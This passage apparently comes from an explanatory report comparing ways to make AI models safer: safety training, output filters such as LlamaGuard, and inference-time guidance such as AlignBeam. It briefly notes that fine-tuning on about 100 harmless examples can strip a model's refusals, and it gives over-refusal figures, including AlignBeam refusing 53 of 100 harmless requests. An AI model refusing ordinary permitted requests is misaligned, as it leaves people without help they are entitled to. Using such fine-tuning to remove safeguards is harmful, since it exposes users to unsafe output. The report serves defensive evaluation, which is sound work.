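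Training also leaves its effect in the weights, so the operator doesn't need a second model or extra computation for each request. *TEA* (2026) makes this case for image generators, and adds that methods applied during generation remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts. It also says that training is expensive and can lower quality on unrelated prompts. Further training can undo the effect. Chawla and colleagues cite a finding that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can substantially reduce a model's refusals.

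A filter can block an output completely, which a product of distributions can't. It also works on finished text, so it doesn't matter which model wrote it or what vocabulary that model uses. But a filter can only accept or reject an answer, while guidance can lead the model to a better one, such as a clothed figure instead of a blank image. LlamaGuard also refused more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones than AlignBeam did.

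Distribution arithmetic is most useful where retraining isn't practical or where users need different levels of protection. Schramowski and colleagues give the example of an adult artist and a four-year-old using the same image generator. The method may also suit an operator whose fine-tuning has made a chat model less safe. In one test, training Llama's chat model on wealth-management conversations lowered its Sorry-Bench score from 83.6 to 75.7 percent, and AlignBeam raised it to 85.0. But with AlignBeam, the model also refused 53 of 100 harmless requests.

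Operators can combine these defences. For sensitive uses, such as a service for children, Schramowski and colleagues recommend keeping a separate image checker even at the maximum setting. They also found that safety guidance worked better on a model whose developers had filtered sexual content out of the training data. But combinations don't always help. Adding AlignBeam to Meta's chat model lowered its WildJailbreak score from 62.2 to 52.0 percent, so an operator who adds guidance to an already aligned model should test the two together, on both disguised and obvious requests.
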